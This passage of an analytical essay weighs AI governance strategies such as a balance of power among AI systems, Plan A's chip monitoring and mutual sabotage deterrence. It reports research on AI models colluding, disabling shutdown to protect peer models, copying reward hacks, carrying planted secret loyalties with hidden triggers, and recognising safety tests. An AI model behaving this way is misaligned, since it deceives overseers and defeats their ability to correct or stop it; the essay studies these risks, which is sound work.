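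A balance of power would therefore probably need some monitoring of newcomers, though the monitoring would not have to be perfect. Suppose newcomers make 100 serious attempts in a century. If inspectors alone stop 95% of them early, the chance that none succeeds is 0.6%. If defences alone stop 99% of attacks, the chance is 37%. With both, it is 95%, assuming that they fail independently and that the defences work equally well against every kind of attack. If newcomers can choose a weapon that has no defence, only the inspectors can stop them, and the chance falls back to 0.6%.

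## Whether aligned systems would go on checking one another

Finally, the case for a balance of power assumes that the AI systems will keep restraining one another and any newcomer for as long as the danger lasts. This assumption could fail even if the systems all start out equally capable and apparently aligned. They might share an undetected flaw, join forces against people, or secretly serve the same faction. Competition might also favour the systems that do least for people, or people might lose influence even if every system obeys its owner.

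### Shared flaws

An AI system can report a rival's mistake only if it recognises the mistake. Developers train their systems by similar methods on similar data, so the systems may make the same mistakes.

Current models often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that rise and fall together exactly, so asking all three models was only slightly more informative than asking one. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more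 similar as models become more capable, which is a problem for a strategy that relies on very capable systems to check one another.

Using models from different developers may help less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

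*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time if their errors were independent, and 4.2% of the time if the correlation were 0.36. In one set of tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example, that would reduce shared errors only to 3.3%, whereas halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce them to 2%. In the tests, pairing models from different families had almost no effect on the number of shared errors.

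Inspectors can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, and any model that accepts both must be wrong about one. This method found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It missed the rest because at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so the models did not both contradict themselves.

These experiments concern factual mistakes, and two systems that get the same facts wrong can still have different goals. But the experiments matter for a balance of power because each power would probably rely on its own AI to judge whether a rival's AI was safe.

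### Would misaligned systems divide the spoils?

Misaligned systems might also cooperate deliberately. In the LessWrong discussion that Kokotajlo started, Lukas Finnveden argued that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably work together to overthrow humanity and "divide the spoils". Another participant, GideonF, suggested that one of them might do better by siding with people. If three systems split the future's resources equally, each would get a third, but people might offer one of them 80% to defeat the other two.

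If the losers get nothing and everyone keeps their promises, the system should accept when its chance of winning alongside people is above 42%, which is a third divided by 80%.

Thane Ruthenis objected that people could neither enforce such a deal nor verify that it was genuine, so the superintelligence would betray them once they stopped being useful. If people asked it for tools to check its honesty, Ruthenis argued, it would sabotage the tools. Even a mathematical proof would not be safe, because the superintelligence could exploit a bug in the proof-checking software or a predictable human misunderstanding of what the tool did.

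If this objection is right, the alliance of AI systems might still break up, but people would lose anyway. A system that sided with people while planning to betray them would expect to keep everything instead of 80%, so a 33% chance of winning would be enough for it to prefer their side. Finnveden accepted that collusion was not certain, though he doubted that humanity would credibly offer such a large share.

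Misaligned systems might also have trouble trusting one another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the systems in their model cannot make lasting bargains. But superintelligent systems might be able to inspect one another's code or jointly build a new system to enforce their agreement, and people could do neither unaided. One aligned superintelligence could examine a proposed deal on people's behalf, but they would still have to know which system was aligned.

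A system might also fail to restrain another even if it did not want power for itself. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that every model tested sometimes went against its instructions in order to protect another model, for example by disabling a shutdown process. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models might be copying patterns in human data or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either tendency would be a problem if a balance of power required one system to help shut down another. The scenarios were artificial, so the results do not show how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use.

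### How cheating spread between AI agents

Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, to study whether agents pick up cheating from one another. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that Vaid fixed the design and analysis in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid told agents not to write code specially for the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work, which usually showed whether an automatic check had accepted it.

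| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the check had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| No cheating neighbour, in a network of 256 agents | 2% |
| At least one cheating neighbour, in the same networks | 44% |

The AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw its verdicts cheated too. In another experiment, copying fell only from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the cheat and penalised it.

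In the first round, when the record was still empty and so offered no example of cheating, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this largely to one sentence in the instructions, which said the check would accept any code that passed the visible tests.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating much more than rejection did, if they came early. With one cheater in the record and no label on its work, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the check had accepted a cheat, however, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

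A balance of power could run into a similar problem if the powers let one violation pass and their AI systems treated it as a precedent. But the experiments are only loosely comparable to that situation. About 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, so the results mostly show how copies of one system influence each other. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A teammate's cheat also showed agents how to pass the test, so some may have copied it because it worked, not because they thought it was allowed.

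The habit of cheating did not always last. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, where the check had accepted no cheats, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem.

Models also differed a great deal. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could see that a cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is some evidence that a system can resist its peers, and a reason to want systems from different developers. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so choosing a particular developer doesn't guarantee this resistance. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent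 Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in 2026 in which misbehaviour seems to have spread through a group of OpenAI agents, with no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop it.

Training AI systems to report violations may not be enough. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A system that reported every violation in exercises might therefore fail to report one in a real crisis.

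This evidence doesn't prove that future systems will collude or ignore violations, since they will differ from today's models and developers may find better training methods. Good behaviour now is also weak evidence about much more capable systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, says he thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. Vaid's most useful result for a balance of power is that testing a model alone can miss how it behaves in a group.

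### Secret loyalties

A system with a secret loyalty might pass every ordinary test of alignment and still serve a faction at a critical moment. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the beneficiary could be a foreign state, a company or a single executive. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out that public scrutiny and market pressure might restrain a loyalty that a developer declares, but not a secret one.

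The research agenda describes simple examples of AIs with hidden loyalties. Lamerton and Roger trained versions of Qwen-2.5, a freely available model, to favour a particular party under certain conditions. Auditors who could only observe the models' behaviour could not reliably tell them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for. Using a second AI to monitor the first may not solve the problem, because an attacker could tamper with both. In another experiment, 32 corrupted training examples were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a safety filter.

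A balance of power has an advantage against secret loyalties. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that these are less likely than misalignment to affect every developer at once. If alignment is very hard, everyone may fail at it, but someone who wants to control every leading system would have to compromise every leading company. A government that distrusted one model could therefore have two others check that model's work. Auditors could also test a model's behaviour towards each high-priority beneficiary, since by the essay's count there are only about 25, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies.

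This protection fails if one actor compromises all the developers or if one developer pulls so far ahead that no comparable system can check its work. According to the essay, the second is more likely than not. Once AI systems train their successors, a loyalty could also pass from each generation to the next without further help from the person who planted it.

A balance can fail well before every system is compromised. If an intelligence service secretly controlled three of five equally powerful systems, it would have 60% of their combined power, while outsiders still saw five independent rivals. Domestic factions are even harder for rivals to deal with. For example, a president might want the national AI to obey him personally instead of the constitution. Other countries could be the first to suspect this, but they would have no obvious right to inspect the system, and the president could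 dismiss their warnings as foreign interference.

### Competition and spending on people

Even loyal and well-aligned systems could slowly fall behind rivals that spent less on people. Suppose two AI powers start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 20% a year. The other spends a tenth of that growth on people's welfare and grows by 18%. After a century, the second has 16% of their combined resources. If the growth rates were 100% and 90%, its share would be 0.6%.

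The more generous power would still be far richer than when it started, so people who depended on it might notice nothing wrong. They would discover the problem only when they needed that power to restrain the other one.

Gradual changes in the systems could have a similar effect. AI systems that keep learning from one another may drift away from the goals their developers gave them. There are far more ways to move away from human interests than towards them, so even random drift is likely to make matters worse. But with several systems, developers can replace one that has drifted while the others keep working.

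The arithmetic also assumes that helping people brings no competitive benefit. But a company that people trust may attract more customers and better treatment from governments. This benefit would last only as long as people had money or political power of their own. A rule that made every power spend the same share of its resources on people would also stop the generous ones from falling behind, but somebody would have to enforce it.

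### Losing influence while every system obeys

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose that power even if no AI system disobeyed or tried to seize control. Like governments, other institutions treat people well partly because they need them. Companies depend on workers and customers, and culture depends on people to create it and decide what to pass on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after anyone who no longer contributes.

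The losses can reinforce one another. If most income comes from AI, people have less money to influence politics. Companies that benefit can use their wealth to lobby against limits on AI, and AI-generated media can make the change seem normal. Each decision to replace a person may be sensible for whoever makes it, since a company that keeps more expensive workers will lose business to competitors that don't. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of human influence could be permanent.

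Mutual checking would do little to stop a government from replacing its civil servants with obedient AI. Rival powers would be looking for attacks and secret projects, and the replacement would break no agreement. It would also put pressure on the others to do the same, because a country that slowed down to keep people in charge would risk falling behind. A balance of power could therefore make the problem worse.

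One reply is that people would still own the AI systems and the capital, and would know what was happening. If the results became obviously bad, owners could put their AI to other uses, consumers could choose different media, and voters could elect politicians who would change the rules. Honest AI systems could warn people in time, even if they were not perfectly aligned. On this view, people would be disempowered only if they watched it happen for years without using the power they still had.

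The reply is convincing for harms that people can see early and a single government can fix. It is weaker where everybody can see the danger but nobody wants to act first. AI developers keep building AI despite the risks they describe, often arguing that somebody else would build it anyway. Harm may also become obvious only after people have lost the means to reverse it, especially if AI-generated media has changed what they want.

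Competition does not always override human interests. Most rich democracies spend more on pensions than on their armed forces, although pensioners do little to help a country compete. But pensioners vote, and workers expect to become pensioners themselves. Whether AI-rich countries would stay as generous probably depends on whether voters can still influence a government that no longer needs their work.

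### What each power would have to verify

Rivals in a balance of power would each need to know that the others' systems were aligned and had no hidden loyalties, and that nobody was secretly gaining a lead. All three are harder to verify than the number of chips in a building.

| What inspectors want to know | What they can examine | How a violator could deceive them |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a rival has | Buildings, power use and sales records | By hiding chips at small sites |
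| Whether its AI is aligned | Tests, written reasoning and activity inside the model | With a model that behaves well only when it detects a test |
| Whether its AI has a hidden loyalty | The same, plus training records and staff | With a loyalty that stays inactive until a rare trigger |
| Whether it is secretly ahead | Chips, research and released models | By keeping its best methods and models to itself |

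An AI system, unlike a chip, may behave differently when it is being inspected. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% misaligned when Anthropic tested it for misalignment, apparently because it had recognised the tests. Inspectors could also read a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Anthropic's team is working on methods that examine activity inside the model instead. A rival would have to let inspectors use these methods on its model, which is its most valuable secret, although a guarded building of the kind Baker and colleagues describe might reduce the risk of theft.

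Even if a system passed thousands of realistic tests, that would be little evidence of how it would act if it had a chance to seize power. It may get such a chance only once, and the tests may not have included anything like it.

Proving that a system is aligned would not be enough to reassure a rival government, because an aligned system would still attack if its own government wanted it to. Inspectors would need to know both whether the system was reliable and which orders it would accept. Governments already face this problem with one another's armies, and they rely on deterrence because they cannot inspect intentions.

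Hidden loyalties are harder to rule out than general misalignment, because the system may behave normally until it meets a trigger. If the trigger were a password of 16 random letters, trying every possibility at a billion a second would take more than a million years. Investigators would have a better chance of finding the person who planted the loyalty, or traces of it in the training records. This resembles the search for a covert chip project, which also depends heavily on whistleblowers.

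To find out whether a rival was secretly ahead, a power would have to start by counting the rival's chips. The count would put an upper limit on the rival's compute but wouldn't measure what its AI could do. If algorithms improve threefold a year and one country keeps two years of progress secret, its chips will do the work of nine times as many. Other countries could test the models it released, but it might keep a better one for itself. Publishing research, as Plan A proposes, would help with this problem, although a laboratory could still withhold its best idea.

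The inspections would also have to continue for as long as the powers kept changing their systems. Unlike a chip that inspectors have already counted, a model can behave differently after an update. If five powers each replaced their system twice a year, inspectors would have to examine 1,000 systems in a century. If 1% had a dangerous hidden flaw and inspectors caught 90% of the flawed systems, they would probably still miss at least one. The other four powers might be able to contain that system, unless their own had the same flaw.

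## Agreements that combine monitoring with a balance of power

An agreement could combine the two strategies by using inspections to show each power what the others are doing and relying on the powers themselves to punish violations. Inspectors can detect a violation, but they cannot force a nuclear-armed state to obey, so enforcement would fall to its rivals. Those rivals would benefit from inspections because they may not otherwise know when one of them is about to pull ahead.

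Three proposals combine monitoring with a balance of power. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other. Multi-sovereign deterrence adds an international body that controls most of the world's advanced chips. Mutual assured AI malfunction needs no treaty, because states deter one another by threatening sabotage.

### How Plan A would work

Plan A appeared in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario in which the two countries delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast, and assumes that American leaders choose wisely while every other country follows its own interests. The group puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author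 returns with a plan to change the ending*.

The deal starts with the two governments taking joint control of the supply of new chips, tracking down about 98.5% of the existing ones, and moving them all to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could enter. Devices there would monitor what the chips were doing. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology could be ready in a year or two, and 80,000 Hours reports that it might add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could check the results without a world regulator.

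Companies would also have to publish how they train their models and what their research data centres are doing, though not their customers' conversations. Kokotajlo argues that an auditor who visits once a month leaves a company a month to cheat, and that a few auditors might not recognise dangerous training disguised as safety research. If the records went online as the work happened, rival companies and foreign governments could read them too, and they would have a motive to find problems. A milder version would rely on outside auditors. In *total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member at the AI evaluation group METR is optimistic about how far auditors could get, but warns that anything less than full transparency would make it harder to know whether powerful AI systems deserve trust.

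Existing companies would keep training models, but only up to a capability limit that the two governments would raise together. People everywhere could use the resulting systems.

From 2035 to 2040 the ceiling would stay at the level of the best human experts. The plan does not assume that AI systems at this level would be aligned, so developers would confine them to secure data centres with such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything the confined systems did. Vast numbers of the confined systems would work on alignment. If they had solved it by 2040, governments would hand some of their powers to aligned AI before anyone built a superintelligence; otherwise, the pause could continue.

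The pause would limit AI capability but still allow rapid economic growth. In the scenario, output roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work, while the rest live on a government dividend. Such fast growth could upset the balance of power. If two economies started at the same size and one grew by 150% a year and the other by 100%, the first would be about nine times as large after ten years. The countries therefore cap their growth and confine AI-driven industry to special zones that all of them can monitor.

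### Mutually assured compute destruction

If there were no penalty for leaving the deal, a country could leave and use all the chips it had built since the deal began. Plan A would therefore let each side destroy the other's new chips, ideally without killing anyone.

Under the plan, new American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from China, and new Chinese chips would need messages from the United States. In case this system is hacked, the plan has a cruder backup. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Kokotajlo expects that if hostile troops approached, the staff would destroy the chips rather than surrender them. He thinks this would be less likely to start a world war than missiles aimed at data centres outside Washington. Each country would also keep a stock of chips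 beyond its rival's reach, equal to what it had before the deal, so that if the deal collapsed, both sides would be roughly where they started.

Canadians might not want to host Chinese data centres that American troops could seize. Kokotajlo replies that other countries would volunteer, because hosting the chips would give them money and some power over how AI develops. He accepts that the negotiations over who could destroy what might fail.

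A country that used this power could expect to lose its own new chips in return. Kokotajlo wants that loss to be large enough that no government destroys a rival's computers over a tariff, but small enough that a government would still use the power to prevent its own subjugation.

### The dry tinder objection

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that if the deal collapsed, the chips accumulated under it could make an intelligence explosion far more dangerous. Plan A holds back software while the stock of chips grows. Compute would grow about fivefold a year until 2033 and more slowly afterwards, increasing about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Growth in compute by a factor of *C* therefore makes the explosion about *C*^0.7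 times as fast.

| When the deal collapses | Growth in compute since 2030 | How much faster the explosion runs | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | About 600 times | 14 hours |

The exact figures depend on extrapolating one estimate very far. If research speed rose only with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes in his model of a pause, the explosion would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040, which would still leave governments very little time to react.

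Techniques would accumulate along with chips, because companies would have to publish new methods even when regulators had banned their use. A violator could then adopt all the banned methods at once. More companies and countries would also be able to start an intelligence explosion, and any of them might do so out of fear that another was about to.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. If an ordinary intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But suppose the risk were 10%, because a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion driven by software. The deal would remove that shortage, so its collapse could leave people in much greater danger than having no deal at all.

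### Detecting a breach, destroying the chips and choosing to do it

Davidson doubts that the threat of destruction would solve this problem, because the other side would have to detect a breach within days, or perhaps hours. Otherwise the violator could copy its new models and methods to a safe place and have a head start in rebuilding even if it lost its data centres. It could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring equipment. Public records would make it hard to run a large forbidden project openly. But in a LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a reader noted that the plan itself admits that a violator could hide research inside innocent-looking data.

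The other side would then have to destroy the chips before the violator could protect them. The violator might already have disabled the shutdown mechanism and have troops ready to fly in, so Davidson suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centres. A third AI power would make enforcement harder. If some European data centres were within America's reach and the rest within China's, the United States could not stop a European breach without Chinese help. China and Europe could also cheat together.

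Davidson worries most about whether a government would choose to act against a violation. If the United States broke the deal, China would know that destroying American data centres meant losing its own. Fear of retaliation would therefore deter China from enforcing the deal, just as it deters a nuclear first strike.

Destroying the data centres would not be enough either, because a country with chip factories and billions of robots could quickly replace them. Its rival would have to destroy the factories and robots too, which would be most of the physical economy, at a time when hardly anyone had a job to fall back on. Davidson points out that NVIDIA successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying most of an economy would be far greater.

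China would have another reason to hesitate. Under the plan, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%, a ratio of less than two to one. If both lost their new chips and had to rely on their old stocks, the United States would have ten times as much compute as China.

The threat would also lose credibility over time. Suppose a government would lose a tenth of everything it valued by destroying the chips. If destruction were certain to work, the government should act if it sees more than a 10% chance of losing everything because of the breach. Once half of what it valued depended on AI, that chance would have to be above 50%. The economy would depend more on AI throughout the 2030s, so governments would become less willing to act as the accumulated chips became more dangerous.

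Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that governments would accept damage to their own economies to prevent something they feared more, and would settle smaller disputes by ordinary diplomacy. But he accepts that the threat could fail. In his example, a new American president favours AI, and some companies believe they have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments have doubts, but not enough to wreck their own economies, so they let the companies proceed and hope they are right. He thinks this would still be much safer than today's race, because scientists would have had years to study the systems and criticise the companies' arguments.

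His reply is persuasive about breaches that are obviously catastrophic, but weaker for a misaligned system that seems safe, which is the kind of failure Plan A most needs to prevent. Davidson still sympathises with the plan, but fears that it would let China catch up and then win a race if the deal collapsed.

### Hardware or software

Davidson would rather freeze hardware, with governments banning new data centres and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed, nobody would have a huge stock of unused chips, and building one would take years. Governments could also change their minds more easily, because they could add chips later if software proved too risky, whereas owners would fiercely resist destroying chips they already had.

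The drawback is that covert projects can copy software. To reduce this risk, Davidson suggests improving security and favouring methods that work only on a large scale or on particular hardware. More efficient systems may also be harder to supervise. Today's models do much of their reasoning in words, but later ones might reason in strings of numbers that nobody can read.

With plenty of chips, developers could keep the readable kind. Kokotajlo gives the example of a safety technique that needs ten times as much compute. If compute were still growing fast, developers could make up for that within a year or two, but with a fixed stock of chips their work would go ten times more slowly. He also expects new designs to break existing safety methods more often than larger versions of familiar models would. Even so, he calls Davidson's alternative very reasonable and would be happy with it. Another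 participant in the LessWrong discussion thinks heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could by themselves provide an extra 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

The choice depends partly on whether a covert project or the open collapse of the agreement is the greater danger. The AI Futures Project imagines a covert project with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, at a time when legal projects use about 100 million for research. A project with 200 times less compute would be about 40 times slower, by the group's rule. Kokotajlo concludes that anyone who thinks a small covert project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the big companies to get there much sooner, and should be even more afraid of the current race.

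A freeze looks better if governments expect the deal to break down suddenly, but growth looks better if they expect the deal to hold while somebody cheats in secret, because growth leaves covert projects further behind. Davidson's argument about keeping options open favours starting with a freeze, since nobody yet knows whether inspectors could detect a breach within hours. A reader of Forethought's post objected that governments would struggle to agree on which software research was safe. Plan A has the same difficulty, because it also requires governments to hold back some research.

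### Who would decide what is too dangerous

In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Such AI would be valuable, but it would undermine the safety tests that developers run before release. Chinese regulators approve of the research, while American regulators want to ban it. The American president phones Xi Jinping, and after they argue and threaten each other, Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. More generally, a practice becomes illegal when most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

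The blogger 1a3orn objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that this is not a decision procedure. Treaties normally replace some bargaining with rules, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. Under Plan A, the last resort when talks fail is the destruction of both economies, and 1a3orn asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Adding a tie-breaking rule may be hard, since China and the United States would each probably reject any rule that suited the other.

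One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better arrangement if someone proposed one. Until then, the author argued, transparency and the threat of destruction would still be significantly better than neither. 1a3orn answered that governments might refuse to sign without clearer rules. American leaders, for instance, would foresee that China might one day decide it depended less on AI chips than the United States did, and destroy everyone's chips to gain an advantage.

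Regulators might also be too slow. A LessWrong reader gave a satirical example in which an Indian company improves its AI with a new method and publishes only a vague account of it. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they were worried about a floating data centre harming fish. By the time the regulator has raised the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method. The reader doubts that such a system could do more than halve the speed of algorithmic progress.

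A related criticism is that Plan A depends on how the people who interpret the evidence behave. They have to decide whether a discrepancy in a chip count is a clerical error or a sign of a covert project, and whether a company's safety argument is sound. In the failure scenarios the plan describes, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to companies or leaders explain the warnings away.

Kokotajlo agrees that this is a serious problem, and calls bad decisions by regulators the group's "number one concern". Plan A would give regulators more time and information, and they would hear from a company's rivals as well as the company itself, much as a judge hears both sides. He says anyone who is really afraid of regulatory error should choose Plan S and shut everything down. However, rivals are not always reliable critics. They might exaggerate a danger to hold back a competitor, or keep quiet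 about a profitable method they hoped to use themselves.

### Whether Plan A would give governments too much power

Séb Krier, who works for an AI developer and used to work for the British government, sees Plan A as central planning by an elite. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* reproduces and answers his nine objections. He thinks a detailed plan leaves too little room for trial and error, and that forcing companies to publish their methods would discourage research. He also doubts that China would let its public see how regulators work. His most serious objection is that Plan A could enable repression. It would give states, which he says have committed more of history's horrors than companies have, devices that monitor data centres and the means to shut down most of the compute used for training. Krier argues that the inspections would catch a country that broke the deal but would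 not stop a government from abusing its new powers.

The AI Futures Project replied that it proposes no central planner. Private companies would work on alignment in their own ways, regulators would ban only the most dangerous research, and a slower pace would allow ten more years of trial and error. The plan also aims to reduce research into new algorithms. The group argued that the American government can already look inside data centres, and that publication would let the public and other countries see what the government sees.

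Several readers thought this reply unfair to Krier. One complained that it treated honest disagreements as misrepresentations. Another pointed out that a government loses political support when it uses existing powers and can be defeated in court, so new powers would make a difference. One of the plan's authors conceded that the plan would give governments a larger role in AI, which is a real disadvantage if they are likely to use that role badly.

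Privacy is a good test of Krier's objection. According to 1a3orn, Plan A would fully guarantee that companies do not keep customers' queries, but only for at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. A weaker guarantee would cover 100 million, and up to 100 billion would have none. People would be using AI for nearly everything, yet the full guarantee would cover only about a millionth of the compute. A Plan A author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. But a balance of power gives no country a reason to enforce a promise of privacy abroad. China, for example, would punish an American breach that threatened China, but not American surveillance of Americans.

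### Multi-sovereign deterrence

Multi-sovereign deterrence is closer to centralised monitoring. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's frontier computing at a few secure sites and supervise all advanced AI development there. Members could use the resulting systems for approved purposes, and the organisation would monitor their use, because a country could obey every limit on training and still use permitted AI to design weapons or build factories that could later make them.

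The new organisation would be based on the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four other countries put industries essential to war under a joint authority in the early 1950s. It could punish a violator by restricting its access to the best AI models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing in general. Harsher penalties would need larger majorities.

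Members could also act without the organisation. About 30% of them, voting together, could switch off a data centre. In an extreme case, a single state could attack one. The data centres would be far from cities to limit the harm. If somebody captured the organisation, other countries could still stop it. A violator would also have to worry about many governments, not just one rival that might back down.

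The low voting threshold makes a violator easier to stop but an abusive shutdown more likely, the same trade-off as with divided keys. With 20 members, six could order a shutdown, so six close allies could do so whenever they liked. If members acted independently and each had a 10% chance of supporting an unjustified shutdown, the chance of one happening would be about 1%. If each member's chance were 20%, it would rise to about 20%.

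This design would also bring back the danger that Forethought sees in a single AI project, since one organisation would control the most advanced AI.

Creating the organisation could be dangerous too. Under the proposal, countries such as France and Britain would warn that they regard the development of very advanced AI outside a cooperative framework as a threat. They would announce possible responses, escalating from economic measures to missile strikes as a last resort. These warnings might persuade reluctant governments to negotiate, but they might also start the kind of war that the organisation is supposed to prevent.

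### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction in 2025, before Plan A came out. Hendrycks complained in the LessWrong discussion that Plan A used a version of the idea without credit. The AI Futures Project called this an oversight and promised to add a footnote.

One argument is that no great power would let a rival use AI to seize lasting dominance. Spies would watch for such an attempt, and the threatened state would disrupt it, first by covert hacking and if necessary by bombing data centres. A government that expected this would not try. In a more organised version, states would deliberately leave their data centres open to attack and might share control of off-switches. They could then improve their AI at a similar pace.

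Sabotage has some advantages over Plan A's method. It needs no agreement, so it can begin as soon as one state is worried enough. A state that secretly ruins a rival's training run may also keep its own chips, so its threat is more believable than a threat to wreck both economies.

But spies would provide much worse information than resident inspectors and public research records. The threat of sabotage also encourages developers to put their chips in bunkers or spread them over many small sites, which would make later inspections harder. Like other forms of deterrence, sabotage does little against an escaped AI system or a small hidden group.

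Each attack would also carry some risk of war, so sabotage is poorly suited to preventing dangerous AI for a century. It might still deter a race for a few years while governments negotiated something better.

### What the combinations fix and what they add

Plan A removes some of the main weaknesses of a pure monitoring regime. Each country keeps its own regulator, so no central inspectorate can become a tyrant. Small covert projects also matter less. The AI Futures Project argues that 100,000 hidden chips might give their owner a large advantage in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. Under Plan A, it argues, legal projects would be far ahead, and governments could let them speed up if a covert one seemed to be gaining. A reader replied that a clever covert AI would also find much more to take over under Plan A, because the world would be full of robots and data centres.

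Plan A would also improve on a pure balance of power. Rivals would not have to guess how far ahead the leader was, and the shared ceiling would prevent a small lead from growing into dominance. They would have years to solve alignment and could do so together. Newcomers would struggle to obtain unmonitored chips. Multi-sovereign deterrence would share these advantages if the main AI powers joined, but mutual assured AI malfunction would provide few of them because it relies heavily on spies.

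However, transparency could weaken the balance in another way. If all companies could read each other's training methods, their AI systems would probably become more alike and share more flaws.

A system for destroying the world's computers is also dangerous in itself. A hacker, a reckless leader or a misaligned AI might trigger it, or somebody might trigger it by mistake after misreading an ambiguous report. The attack could happen without killing anyone directly, but most people would by then depend on those computers for their income.

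The accumulated chips are the most serious new danger, and this danger grows the longer the deal lasts. Plan A is less exposed to it than a permanent arrangement because it is meant to be temporary. But if alignment took longer than expected, governments would have to extend the pause while the time available to stop a breach shrank from weeks to hours. Few governments could verify a report, consult their allies and decide to wreck their own economy in 14 hours. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval.

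## Handing enforcement to AI systems

Automatically destroying a violator's data centres is one way to have AI systems enforce an agreement that people might fail to keep. Both strategies tend towards AI enforcement if they have to work for centuries. Centralised monitoring needs an inspectorate with honest and competent staff in every generation, while a balance of power needs governments that are still willing to punish violations long after the people who made the agreement have died. Human institutions rarely stay that constant, but an aligned AI system might, because it doesn't retire or face elections.

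Inspectors would probably come to depend on AI anyway, because people could not follow the work of millions of fast AI systems without help. Rival powers might build an AI enforcer together so that neither had to worry about the other's next leader. Alexander argues in *Introducing Plan A* that once AI is fully aligned, the remaining dangers, such as broken deals and nuclear war, come from "misaligned humans doing bad things".

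Either strategy could end in one kind of singleton, in Bostrom's sense: a machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes unnoticed. The strategies would then differ mainly in how the world arrived at it.

### What a treaty-enforcing AI would decide

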